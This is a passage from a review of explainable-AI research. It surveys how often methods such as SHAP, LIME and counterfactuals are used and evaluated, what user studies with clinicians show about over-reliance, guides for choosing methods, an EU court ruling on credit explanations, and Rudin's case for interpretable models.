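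Some searches favour particular methods more directly. Mainali and Weber (2023), in *What’s meant by explainable model*, included only papers that cited SHAP or LIME, to find out how often people check popular methods. Their review suits that purpose but cannot measure how popular the methods are. Eshkiki, Tanhaei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of the Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Informatics*, required each paper to match at least one of five terms: SHAP, LIME, attention mechanisms, counterfactual explanations or decision support. A paper that explained diagnoses with prototypes or influential training cases would appear only if it also used one of those terms.

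Search terms can also help a survey find alternatives to feature attribution. The finance review included "interpretability" as a keyword and covered papers from as early as 2005, long before "XAI" became a common label. This probably helped it find older rule-based systems, such as a credit-scoring model from 2005 and a stock-prediction model from 2011.

The 80% share for SHAP also depends on which papers the review kept. Hettikankanamage and colleagues excluded studies whose only explanation was a heatmap, then dropped 108 of the remaining 152 papers because their journals were not in the top quarter of a ranking. The share therefore describes numerical work in highly ranked journals, and it would probably be much lower if the review had included studies of images.

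The table below brings the reviews together. Because of these differences, its percentages are safer to compare within a row than between rows.

| Review | Field and period | Papers | Explanations used | How researchers checked them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saarela and Podgorelec | Many fields, 2021 to early 2024 | 512 | 79% post-hoc, 12% by design, 9% both | Over 58% no check, 20% anecdotes, 19% metrics, 8% experts |
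| Mainali and Weber | Many fields, 2016–2022 | 187 | 55% SHAP, 9% LIME, 10% several methods, 26% a new method | 81% no check |
| Fotopoulos and colleagues | Cancer imaging, 2017–2024 | 371 | 44% visualisation, 30% feature relevance, 2% examples, 1% simplification | 48% no check, 28% experts or users, 20% mixed, 3% metrics, 2% clinical knowledge |
| Suleiman and colleagues | Kidney disease, 2021–2026 | 169 | 4% SHAP, 5% other approaches, 91% none | No comprehensive check with clinicians |
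| Eshkiki and colleagues | Biomedical informatics, 2023–2025 | 43 | Search terms named SHAP, LIME, attention and counterfactuals | 44% proposed a human-centred check |
| Černevičienė and Kabašinskas | Finance, 2005–2022 | 138 | 45% feature relevance, 18% simplification, 15% local explanation | Not one of the review's research questions |
| Hettikankanamage and colleagues | Numerical prediction, 2017–2023 | 44 | SHAP in 80% | Many computed measures, no structured tests with users |

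### Explanations that nobody checked

In the largest review, by Saarela and Podgorelec, more than 58% of the papers did not evaluate their explanations, and about 20% gave only anecdotal evidence. Between 22% and 27% used experts or metrics, a range that reflects a slight overlap between the categories. The review included only articles that met at least seven of ten quality criteria, so evaluation may be worse in applied work generally.

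Only about 19% of the applied papers used metrics, compared with the 58% that Nauta and colleagues found among papers introducing a method.

Mainali and Weber found the same pattern within a single collection of papers. They counted any experiment on the explanations as an evaluation, even a case study, and still found none in 152 of 187 papers. Of the 49 papers that introduced a new explanation method, 16 evaluated it, compared with 10 of the 102 that only used the SHAP software. Papers that combined several methods fell between those that introduced methods and those that only used them on some other measures, but 6 of these 19 papers included an evaluation, close to the rate for papers introducing new methods, perhaps because comparing methods forces researchers to notice when the methods disagree.

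Researchers who apply an explanation method shouldn't leave all the testing to its inventor, because the quality of an explanation depends on the model and the data. SHAP scores for the same hiring rule changed with the mix of applicants, and anchors imitated models much better on one dataset than on another. Mainali and Weber therefore think that researchers should evaluate an explanation method again for each new application. This would be demanding for a small hospital team, but even a simple test on its own model, such as changing the highest-scoring features and checking how the prediction responds, would be better than relying on someone else's benchmark.

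Validation seems more common in cancer imaging, where 193 of 371 studies included some form of it. The rate was above 70% for ultrasound and mammography but below 45% for CT and MRI, so a single figure for medicine would hide a large difference between closely related specialties. The overall rate may also overstate how common validation is, because Fotopoulos and colleagues excluded studies that mentioned explainability only superficially. Many of the 193 studies used checks that could not have shown whether an explanation was faithful to the model.

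### Checks that test only plausibility

Experts or users provided the main check in 104 of the cancer-imaging studies. Researchers interviewed radiologists, surveyed them or ran usability tests, but the experts typically judged only whether an explanation seemed reasonable. Another 74 studies used mixed methods, usually expert feedback together with some other measure, and 10 relied on metrics alone, so at most 84 of the 371 studies used any quantitative metric. Fewer still measured the quality of the explanations, because most of the metrics measured how well the model predicted cancer, and a model can be very accurate while its heatmap highlights the wrong region.

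The kidney studies illustrate how little an expert's approval may prove. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease partly from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. In 122 of the 169 studies, the model was meant to recognise disease that was already present, often from creatinine and similar measurements. A kidney specialist will naturally find explanations of such models convincing when they rank creatinine highly, but would also approve of a method that always put creatinine first, whatever the model did.

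Suleiman and colleagues found no study that had comprehensively tested its explanations with clinicians. Two studies compared their models with the judgement of clinicians or other experts, but neither included an explicit explanation method.

Innani and colleagues separate two questions that expert review tends to merge. "Causal validity" is whether the highlighted feature influences the model's prediction, and "causability" is whether the explanation gives a pathologist a clinically useful understanding. If a heatmap marks a tumour, a researcher can test causal validity by covering the tumour and checking whether the prediction changes, although this has the usual weakness of deletion tests. A pathologist can judge causability by comparing the marked region with established grading criteria.

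An expert's rejection of an explanation is often more informative than approval. If a heatmap highlights the edge of a slide, either the model is using something it shouldn't or the heatmap is wrong. But in cancer imaging, very few studies used expert feedback to change the model. Most added the explanation after the model was finished, when acting on a worrying result would have taken a lot of work.

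Some figures for human involvement may also overstate how often methods are tested with people. Eshkiki and colleagues report that 44% of their 43 papers proposed human-centred validation, compared with the 8% that had expert evaluation in the largest review. However, the papers that proposed validation did not necessarily carry it out, and the reviewers had picked the 43 as the most relevant of 86 suitable papers. Reviews limited to studies with clinicians or other users give a better idea of what such tests find.

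### Why attribution is so common

Feature attribution is probably popular partly because its software is easy to use. Mainali and Weber attribute the popularity of SHAP and LIME partly to easy-to-use libraries, and Fotopoulos and colleagues give ease of implementation as a main reason heatmaps and SHAP dominate. This fits the survey of practitioners, in which just over half had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented. By May 2023, the papers that introduced SHAP and LIME each had more than 12,000 citations, compared with about 2,200 for influence functions. Some papers cite a method to criticize it rather than use it, so the gap in actual use could be larger or smaller.

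The type of data clearly affects which attribution method people use. In CT studies, SHAP was more common than Grad-CAM (50 studies to 29), while in mammography Grad-CAM was more common (19 to 3). This is probably because many CT studies first convert the scan into numerical measurements of the tumour, which suit SHAP, while Grad-CAM suits networks that read the image directly. But rules, surrogate trees and counterfactuals also work well on tables of numbers, so tabular data does not explain why an engineer would choose SHAP over these methods.

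Lower accuracy may discourage people from using models that are interpretable by design. Fotopoulos and colleagues cite evidence that such models score 5% to 7% lower than black boxes on AUC, a standard measure of how well a model separates patients with a disease from those without it. This gap doesn't seem to be universal, since some studies in their collection reported that simplified models predicted at least as well as black boxes. Accuracy isn't a reason to choose SHAP over a counterfactual, though, because both leave the original model unchanged.

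Habit is harder to measure. The best evidence for it is that many researchers treat explanations as a sort of add-on, as Saarela and Podgorelec note. Early cancer-imaging studies, for example, tended to give vague aims such as "to improve interpretability". Researchers with no particular question in mind have little reason to look beyond the method everyone else uses. More recent studies have more specific aims, such as matching the model's output to the criteria radiologists use for breast lesions. If that trend continues, it should become easier to tell when a familiar method is the wrong one.

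Regulation gives people a reason to explain a model, but it does not obviously favour attribution. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 classes AI for cancer diagnosis as high-risk, and a hospital must be able to interpret such a system's output and use it appropriately. A prototype or a rule might meet that requirement as well as a heatmap, or better. The Act came too late to influence most of the papers in these reviews, but older regulations may have had some effect in finance, where interpretable models are relatively common. In the largest review, finance accounted for 9% of uses of linear or logistic regression and 6% of uses of tree-based models, but only 1% of uses of neural networks. Saarela and Podgorelec think this shows that people in finance are especially keen to see how their models work.

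Fotopoulos and colleagues worry that explanations could become a "checkbox" feature. A company that only needs to show that its product includes an explanation will probably choose the quickest one to produce.

### When attribution suits the task

The simplest defence of attribution is that it is meant to show what researchers often want to know. Saarela and Podgorelec list the reasons each paper gives for needing explanations, and attribution suits some of them well. Bhambra and colleagues, who classified galaxies from photographs, wanted to know which parts of a picture mattered to the network. Li and colleagues, who built a detector for face masks, wanted to verify its predictions. A heatmap that highlights the wall behind a person would warn them that the detector may be relying on the background. Nobody in these cases needs advice about what to change, as a rejected applicant might.

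Other reasons on the list call for causal knowledge. Alshehri and colleagues monitored groundwater quality and hoped that knowing the important features would show which of them to improve first. Diaz and colleagues wanted to learn why valuable customers leave a company and then prevent it. Both aims involve changing something, but a high score shows at most that the model relies on a feature, which may be only a symptom of the real cause. If customers who are about to leave tend to call the help line, a model may rely heavily on those calls, but closing the help line would not make the customers stay. Counterfactuals would not solve this problem either without causal knowledge.

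Attribution can also be unsuitable for its audience, even when it answers the right question. Arrotta and colleagues used sensors to recognise people's daily activities. They considered heatmaps informative for data scientists but hard for other users to understand, so they converted the heatmaps into sentences. The sentences still conveyed attributions, but they addressed a problem that computed measures of faithfulness would not have revealed.

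Some applications may not need explanations, in which case the absence of counterfactuals or concepts doesn't matter. Innani and colleagues describe a panel of 37 experts convened by ESMO, a European society for cancer specialists, to set requirements for AI tests that guide cancer treatment. The panel considered good performance and the ability to work on new patients essential, but explainability only recommended. On this view, a clinical trial can justify using a tool even if nobody can explain each prediction. Innani and colleagues themselves think explanations matter more for predicting how a patient will respond to treatment than for outlining structures on a slide, because a pathologist can check the outline directly.

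## Experiments with people who use the explanations

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of medical images such as X-rays and MRI scans. In several of these studies, example-based and concept-based explanations were associated with improvements in both clinicians' opinions and their measured performance. Feature attribution was more clearly linked to favourable opinions than to better decisions.

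Attribution was by far the most studied family. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) found a similar imbalance in 82 user studies covering images, patient records and other data. In both reviews, one study could count under several headings. A dash means the review had no such category.

| Kind of explanation | Medical imaging (51 studies) | Healthcare in general (82 studies) |
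|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 37 | 58 |
| Examples | 11 | 14 |
| Counterfactuals | Included in examples | 8 |
| Concepts | 6 | – |
| Rules | 1 | 10 |
| Context from the data | – | 20 |
| Interpretable by design | 4 | – |
| Uncertainty | 2 | – |

Even less is known about the alternatives than these numbers suggest. Six of the eight healthcare studies with counterfactuals combined them with another kind of explanation, so any benefit could have come from either. Only four of the 82 studies explicitly compared explanation methods.

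Most of the studies were also small. The imaging studies had between 1 and 118 participants, with a median of 10. If ten clinicians each tossed a coin to choose between two explanations, one would win by at least 7 to 3 about a third of the time. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias, 13 a moderate risk and 8 a low risk (these add up to 52, so one of the counts must be wrong). They automatically gave the high rating to any study with fewer than ten clinicians.

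### How strong the case for examples and concepts is

Ud Din and colleagues cite one low-risk study in support of example-based explanations and one in support of concept-based ones. The first compared counterfactual X-rays with heatmaps, but its participants were members of the public. In the second, 46 clinicians at six hospitals looked at fetal ultrasound scans with explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality. They judged the explanations useful in 75% of cases, which is encouraging but doesn't show that they made better decisions.

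Two smaller studies measured decisions. Cabitza and colleagues showed 16 clinicians similar past cases, and diagnostic accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In a later study, they gave ten clinicians evidence both for and against a diagnosis, which improved accuracy and brought trust closer to the AI's reliability. Both studies deliberately made people think harder before accepting advice, so the improvements may have come from the extra thought rather than the type of explanation. Heatmaps for two competing diagnoses might have had a similar effect.

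Studies of prostate MRI come closest to comparing attribution methods with concept-based explanations within one specialty. Ten radiologists rated several attribution methods poorly, mainly because the highlighted areas were inaccurate, and a companion study found that such methods did not help radiologists detect lesions. Seven radiologists who used a concept-based system reported better understanding and trust, and they were more accurate on PI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a prostate lesion looks. But the studies used different systems, and the concept-based one was also interactive.

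Ud Din and colleagues also mistakenly count an experiment by Gallée and colleagues among attribution's failures, although it tested concepts and prototypes. *Proto-Caps*, a paper on the model used in that experiment, reports that six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules with the model's prediction alone, with added scores for visual attributes of the nodule, or with both the scores and prototypes of those attributes. The explanations made the radiologists more accurate when the prediction was correct, but tended to make a wrong diagnosis more likely when it was wrong. With six participants this is weak evidence, but it suggests that concepts and prototypes can mislead experts in the same way as heatmaps.

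### Better opinions and better decisions

The next table shows how many imaging studies measured each outcome directly and what they found. It combines all kinds of explanation.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy of decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
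| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The 23 positive results for accuracy are partly due to the AI's predictions. Jin and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. The surgeons first worked alone, then saw the AI's prediction, and finally saw a heatmap made with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap. Ud Din and colleagues cite the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example of a positive effect, but the heatmap added only 0.8 percentage points, and that difference was not statistically significant. When the heatmap led surgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong.

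Explanations look less helpful when studies compare advice with and without them. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, did not change in six, and got worse in two.

Only four of the imaging studies took place in clinical settings with real patients. In one, 45 emergency physicians were given an AI's reading of chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19, along with Grad-CAM heatmaps, and did not change their diagnoses. In another, which used Grad-CAM to help grade narrowed neck arteries, diagnoses improved significantly across three centres. Attribution can therefore be part of a useful system, but neither result isolates the effect of the heatmap.

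People's reports of their own understanding are an unreliable substitute for testing it. A study of 27 ophthalmologists found that they often overestimated how well they understood six types of AI output. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, a review of 97 papers, reports that Chromik and colleagues found something similar among non-specialists, who became less confident that they understood a model once they had to apply their understanding. Across the 97 papers, explanations usually improved how well people thought they understood a model, but results for tested understanding were mixed.

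### Counterfactual X-rays for the public

The low-risk study in favour of counterfactuals is large and compares them directly with attribution. In *GANterfactual*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and recruited participants through an online work platform. They analysed data from 118 people, of whom eight reported experience in healthcare. They randomly assigned each person to see a LIME map, a heatmap from another attribution method called LRP, or a counterfactual X-ray. The counterfactual was the same image altered to get the opposite diagnosis, usually by making the lungs clearer or more opaque.

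Participants saw 12 X-rays, moved a slider to fade in the explanation, and predicted the network's diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues report that counterfactuals did significantly better than both attribution methods on understanding, trust and satisfaction, and that people preferred them by a large margin. This makes sense, since a heatmap can show people where to look but not what a suspicious area should look like, and most people don't know what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray.

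However, the prediction task may have favoured counterfactuals, because participants could work out the diagnosis from the direction of the change. If the altered lungs looked clearer than the original ones, the network must have diagnosed pneumonia. The heatmaps gave no such clue because they showed only the areas that supported the diagnosis, whichever it was. In practice, a patient or doctor would normally see the diagnosis alongside the explanation and wouldn't have to guess it.

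It is also unclear whether the higher trust was a good thing, because the researchers chose the 12 images so that the network was wrong about half of them. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether LIME and LRP helped at all.

### One counterfactual or a range of them

A counterfactual can also give a range. A lender could tell an applicant that any income between £55,000 and £70,000 would have been enough, instead of giving only the figure of £55,000. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested both forms on 236 people who estimated house prices with the help of a model. One group saw only the model's predictions. The others also saw feature importance scores, single counterfactuals or ranges.

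In the first part, participants saw ten facts about each house, the model's prediction and, if their group received one, an explanation. They then estimated the true price. Only the group with ranges was significantly more accurate than the group without explanations. The differences between the three kinds of explanation were not statistically significant, although Röber and colleagues describe the result as clear evidence that ranges are superior. In their statistical model, ranges reduced the error by 0.164 compared with no explanation, single counterfactuals by 0.123 and importance scores by 0.097. The difference between ranges and single counterfactuals was a quarter of the difference between ranges and no explanation.

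The second part tested whether people had learned how the model worked. They saw new houses without predictions or explanations, and estimated both the true price and the model's prediction. No group did significantly better than another on either task. The explanations may have helped people use predictions they were shown without helping them anticipate new ones.

In the last part, participants chose between making the estimate themselves and leaving it to the model. People who had seen ranges chose the model significantly more often than those who had seen no explanations, but the other two groups did not. The estimated odds of choosing the model were about 54 times as high for people who had seen ranges, a figure that is probably so large because many participants chose the same option nearly every time. The effect disappeared when three of the ten facts about a house were hidden, perhaps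 because everyone then relied heavily on the model. People were generally less accurate when they estimated for themselves, so choosing the model was often sensible. The study does not show whether those who had seen ranges could tell when the model was likely to be wrong.

### Why cardiologists preferred SHAP

Specialists may not want the same kind of explanation as members of the public. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist about a prototype that predicts whether heart failure will soon get worse. All 15 saw the same prediction for the same patient, explained by SHAP, counterfactuals and an anchor. Twelve ranked SHAP first, two the anchor and one the counterfactuals. The average ranks were 1.26 for SHAP, 2.20 for counterfactuals and 2.53 for the anchor.

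The participants liked SHAP because its coloured bars gave them a quick overview, and ten said it matched their clinical judgement. Such a match shows only that the explanation is plausible. Ten participants found the anchor too simple because it included only two blood values that they already knew were important.

Counterfactuals caused more practical problems. Six participants misread the three alternative sets of blood values as measurements of the patient over time. One cardiologist pointed out that a suggested sodium level would be "incompatible with life", and worried that someone might wrongly give a transfusion because the table showed a lower risk with more haemoglobin. The lending example showed the same difference between a successful profile and a possible action, but here a mistake could injure a patient.

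The ranking may partly reflect how the explanations were presented. SHAP appeared as a bar chart, the counterfactuals as a table of numbers and the anchor as text, and several participants said they preferred pictures. The counterfactuals might have ranked higher if they had been displayed more clearly. Eight participants wanted a combination of explanations, for example SHAP on the first screen and counterfactuals available for doubtful cases.

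*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies based on interviews and similar methods, and found that hospital staff had difficulty interpreting SHAP plots. Staff preferred simple charts with colour coding and information about the patient. Haas and colleagues used a chart with clear bars and colours and briefly explained how to read it, which may be why it was better received.

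### Explanations of wrong advice

Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, and it can increase even while overall accuracy improves. Suppose a model gives loan officers the right recommendation on 80 of 100 applications. Without explanations, they accept 75 of the 80 correct recommendations and reject 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so they make 85 correct decisions. With persuasive explanations, they accept all 80 correct recommendations but reject only 6 wrong ones. They make 86 correct decisions but accept 14 wrong recommendations instead of 10. If the model later becomes less accurate, this habit will lead to more wrong decisions.

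Haas and colleagues describe an experiment with a similar result. Radiologists who saw heatmaps made more accurate diagnoses than those who saw only the model's output, but they overruled its mistakes less often. A study that reported only accuracy would not have shown this drawback.

Explanations can also persuade people without helping them tell good advice from bad. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how often people abandoned their first choice when the AI suggested another. Among participants without previous experience of AI who saw written explanations, 76.7% switched when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. Bar charts also made this group more willing to accept correct suggestions, but highlighting parts of the input did not. Across all kinds of explanation, participants with AI experience accepted 32.3% of wrong suggestions, compared with 40.2%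 for those without.

Adding detail to an explanation does not necessarily help. Rezaeian and colleagues gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast-cancer model, starting with a confidence score and adding maps of the tumour's location. The clinicians made less accurate diagnoses with the more detailed versions than with the simplest one, and found the detailed versions harder to understand. Their trust in the model did not change significantly, so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed the harm.

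In a separate experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions about mammograms, neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical attributes reduced over-reliance. Ud Din and colleagues left this study out of their main collection because people had designed the explanations by hand. The study is therefore a poor test of any particular method, but it suggests that making a heatmap more accurate would not be enough to reduce over-reliance.

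The two imaging studies that reported a clear safety benefit were those in which Cabitza and colleagues encouraged clinicians to compare cases or arguments. This supports the idea that people catch more mistakes when they have to weigh alternatives. Counterfactuals might also encourage such comparisons, but the X-ray study measured trust without checking whether people rejected wrong diagnoses. The house-price study measured how often people relied on the model without separating its good estimates from its bad ones.

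A loss of trust can be a good result when the AI's advice is wrong. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, explanations lowered clinicians' trust or similar attitudes in three of ten studies, and in two of those three the drop came when the explanation accompanied incorrect advice. Explanations also don't always lead to over-reliance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes an experiment in which they helped clinicians overall to accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. It also reports that over-reliance was more likely when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short.

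Few researchers measure reliance, meaning people's willingness to leave the task to the AI. In the healthcare review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, only two of the 82 studies measured it, while 29 measured trust and 23 measured how well people did the task.

### Why no family has a general lead

Which family of explanations helps people most depends on the task. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* describes an experiment on spotting deceptive reviews in which feature scores improved people's accuracy and examples did not. In a question-answering task, examples helped experts and feature scores helped novices. Hase and Bansal tested several methods, including anchors and prototypes, and found that only LIME on tabular data improved people's performance on tests of how well they understood a model. These results are almost the reverse of the pattern in medical imaging. One possible reason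 is that a highlighted word is easier to interpret than a highlighted patch of lung.

Pičulin and colleagues' audit found that most user studies lack a baseline, so even the best explanation in a comparison may be useless. Sixt and colleagues used a set of example images for each class as a simple baseline. Neither counterfactuals nor concept-based explanations helped people understand the model better than those images did.

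Measuring reliance properly also requires knowing what people would have decided without the AI, because a doctor who agrees with a wrong prediction might have made the same mistake alone. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) criticises earlier research for leaving out this comparison and for studying only over-reliance. People can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice, and an explanation might help prevent that.

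Simplified tasks are another weakness of these experiments. Buçinca and colleagues found that people may prefer one explanation in a simulated task and a different one in a realistic task. In a study of self-driving cars, explanations increased trust in a simulation but not with footage of real roads. Guessing a network's diagnosis is even less like a doctor's work, since the doctor can already see the diagnosis and must decide whether to believe it.

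The evidence shows that adding an explanation does not always make people's decisions safer. It also gives reasons to try explanations based on examples or concepts where heatmaps have failed, particularly in medical imaging. It is too weak to show that either kind is generally better than feature attribution, because the favourable studies mostly involved few clinicians, measured opinions, or changed several things at once.

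A convincing comparison would need many more experts than researchers usually recruit. Mertes and colleagues calculated that they needed 37 people per group to detect a fairly small difference between three kinds of explanation. Five groups of that size, one each for attribution, counterfactuals, similar cases, concepts and predictions without explanations, would require 185 clinicians. Of the 51 imaging studies, the one with the most clinicians had 97, and it was a survey. Having each clinician try every kind of explanation would require fewer people, but experience with one kind could affect how they used the next.

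## Guides for choosing a method

No family of explanations did best on every task in the experiments with users, so a method has to suit the particular person's question. Researchers have proposed several aids for choosing one, including lists of questions, recommended sequences, decision trees and, more recently, software that makes the choice. There is very little evidence that people who use these aids choose better methods.

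### From a user's question to a list of methods

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, interviewed 20 designers and user-experience practitioners and compiled a bank of questions that people might ask about an AI system. It now has 50 questions in nine categories. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, matched the categories to explanation methods. A design team supplies its users' questions and gets candidate methods with links to software. This is a shortened version of their guide:

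| Question | What the answer could contain | Some of the methods listed |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model work overall? | Top features, rules or a small tree | Global feature importance, partial dependence plots, surrogate trees |
| Why this prediction? | Key features, a sufficient rule or similar cases | SHAP, LIME, anchors, prototypes |
| Why not a different prediction? | Changes needed, or typical cases with the other outcome | CEM, prototypes |
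| How could I get a different prediction? | Features to change | CEM, DiCE |
| What would keep the prediction the same? | Sufficient features or rules | CEM, anchors |
| What if this input changed? | The new prediction | Partial dependence plots, an interactive what-if tool |

The other three categories cover performance, training data and output, and lead mostly to standard measures and documentation.

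The guide separates "why" from "how could I get a different prediction", which is the distinction a refused applicant needs. But Liao and colleagues built it from surveys and concentrated on methods in popular toolkits, so it doesn't list TCAV or influence functions. If an auditor asked which old loans had led to a rejection, the guide would direct them to a general description of the training data.

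Liao and colleagues tried the process with a team building a model to predict events such as unplanned hospital admissions. Nine doctors and research nurses came up with 54 questions. All nine asked why a patient was at risk, and six asked how to reduce the risk. For the "why" questions, the team chose another feature-importance method over SHAP and LIME because the team could reuse code from an earlier project. For reducing risk, it chose CEM, whose first suggestions included changing a patient's medical history. One participant had already warned against such advice: "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July". The engineers then blocked changes that nobody could make, and the team linked the remaining suggestions to practical help, such as a vaccine order or a stop-smoking programme.

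The guide led the team to a suitable family of methods, but the first version of the explanation was still unusable. The case is weak evidence for the guide because there was no comparison with a team working without it. The team also included several XAI researchers, so other teams might find the guide harder to apply.

### Sequences, decision trees and databases

*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (Belle and Papantonis, 2021) is for practitioners who might otherwise use SHAP by default. Belle and Papantonis leave readers to decide how much explainability and accuracy matter, and suggest trying transparent models first. If those are not accurate enough, the reader trains an opaque model, scores its features, and then uses a surrogate model to check whether the same features matter globally. Local explanations and plots come last.

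One guide uses the example of Jane, a fictional data scientist at a lender. Jane starts with SHAP, but her colleagues want to know what salary would have changed a decision, so she draws ICE and partial dependence plots. When experts disagree with a rejection, a counterfactual shows that one missed payment caused it. She then uses anchors for similar cases, deletes training cases to see which ones matter, and extracts global rules from the model.

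The story shows well how a new question can require a new method. However, Jane chooses SHAP because it is popular, and she never tests whether an explanation is faithful. Her anchor also seems wrong for its purpose. Under its rule, applicants with a salary above £20,000 and no missed payments get approved, but the case she is explaining is a rejection with a missed payment, so the rule doesn't apply. Belle and Papantonis acknowledge that, without experimental comparisons, their frameworks give only an "intuitive picture" of what the methods can do.

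Speith proposed a decision tree whose first question would be whether the AI system already exists. Later questions would lead to a type of method, and several branches could end in the same method. Speith suggested separate trees for different fields, since some methods may be unsuitable where lives are at stake. Speith also proposed a database in which users would choose properties, such as "visual" and "feature relevance", and get a list of matching methods. Speith built neither tool for the paper, so neither could be tested. Any faults in the classification, such as placing counterfactuals and TCAV under feature relevance, would also carry over to the database.

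*XAIR* organizes the literature by project stage (requirements, design, implementation, evaluation and deployment), so a developer can look up work on the current stage. Because it is a review of other reviews, it can't show whether projects that follow this order produce better explanations. But the timing of the choice matters. The hospital team had settled on a recurrent neural network before it chose any explanations, which ruled out a model interpretable by design.

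### Software that makes the choice

Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that users shouldn't have to pick a technique at all. They describe a user's situation as $\omega=(x,y,\phi)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the prediction and $\phi$ is what the user doesn't understand, including why they want to know. Only some techniques, the set $E^*(\omega)$, can close that gap. The "selection problem" arises when the chosen technique $\hat e$ is not one of them:

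$$\hat e\notin E^*(\omega).$$

One proposal is to have a language model take a question in ordinary words and run a technique that suits it. In the proposal's example, Gemini 2.5 Flash chooses among four techniques for medical images.

Some evidence suggests that people find the choice difficult. Vlases and Morrison cite a study by Sipos and colleagues in which some of the question bank's entries were hard to tell apart, and almost a quarter of the practitioners Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed had not known which method to use. But a language model would face some of the same difficulty. Someone who asks "Why was I rejected?" may want to qualify next time or may suspect discrimination, and the two cases need different explanations. Vlases and Morrison suggest that the system could ask about the user's goal. They leave to future research whether people really choose badly and whether they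 would do better with the language model than without it.

*VirtualXAI* (2025) proposes a recommender that starts from a dataset instead of a question. It finds similar datasets in earlier benchmarks and recommends the models and explanation methods that scored well on them. This could help a developer narrow down the options, but an applicant and an auditor with the same loan data would presumably get the same recommendation. The wider framework uses GPT-generated personas to assess explanations, which is a poor substitute for evidence that real people would benefit.

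*Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) applies a selection framework to fraud detection. It drops families of methods designed for images or text and represents each of the remaining five with a single technique: SHAP, LIME, counterfactuals, a surrogate tree, and similar past cases. Dropping unsuitable families is a sensible first step, but a single technique is weak evidence about a whole family. Anchors and LORE, for example, both produce rules but imitated the same credit models with very different accuracy.

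Other recent guides put more emphasis on the user. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) organises the design of an explanation around who it is for, what it should contain and how to present it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) sorts existing studies by what, why and who, so that designers can find those closest to their own problem. It reports that many studies describe their tasks poorly and test too little with the intended users, which limits their value as a basis for any guide.

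Researchers could test a guide fairly easily by giving several teams the same model and users and having only half of the teams use the guide. The main measure should be how well the users do their task, because a team can follow a guide perfectly and still produce an unhelpful explanation.

### What the EU's top court said about credit decisions

The law can also narrow the choice. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the dispute in February 2025 (case C-203/22). According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet must explain its procedure so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. For this purpose, it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell the customer how far different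 data would have changed the result.

That is optional. In paragraph 62 of the judgment, reproduced in translation on the data-law site datenrecht.ch, the court accepts that a national court could consider such information sufficiently clear. The wording also covers more than a single counterfactual. A range of successful incomes, or an ICE plot with a simple caption, would show how different data would have changed the result.

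The court also ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough to explain a decision to the customer. Dun & Bradstreet had told the customer that certain socio-demographic data were weighted equally, and an Austrian court had already found its explanations inadequate. That statement was vaguer than a list of SHAP scores, but two equal scores of −0.125 could leave a rejected applicant with much the same problem. A lender that sends only scores is therefore taking a legal risk.

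The right to an explanation is also meant to help people check their data and contest a decision. A counterfactual such as "You would have been approved with low debt" may not be enough, because it wouldn't reveal that the lender had recorded the wrong job or address. A safer letter would also include the data the model used. If the lender objects that some of this is a trade secret, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

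### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Most of these guides help people explain a model that is already a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead. A post-hoc explanation may not match the model, which makes it hard to establish whether a decision was based on valid criteria or who is responsible for it. An interpretable model avoids this mismatch because people can read the model itself. Rudin also rejects the common claim that interpretable models are less accurate. As Speith summarises the argument, they could solve most machine-learning problems, if not all, given enough time and expertise. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

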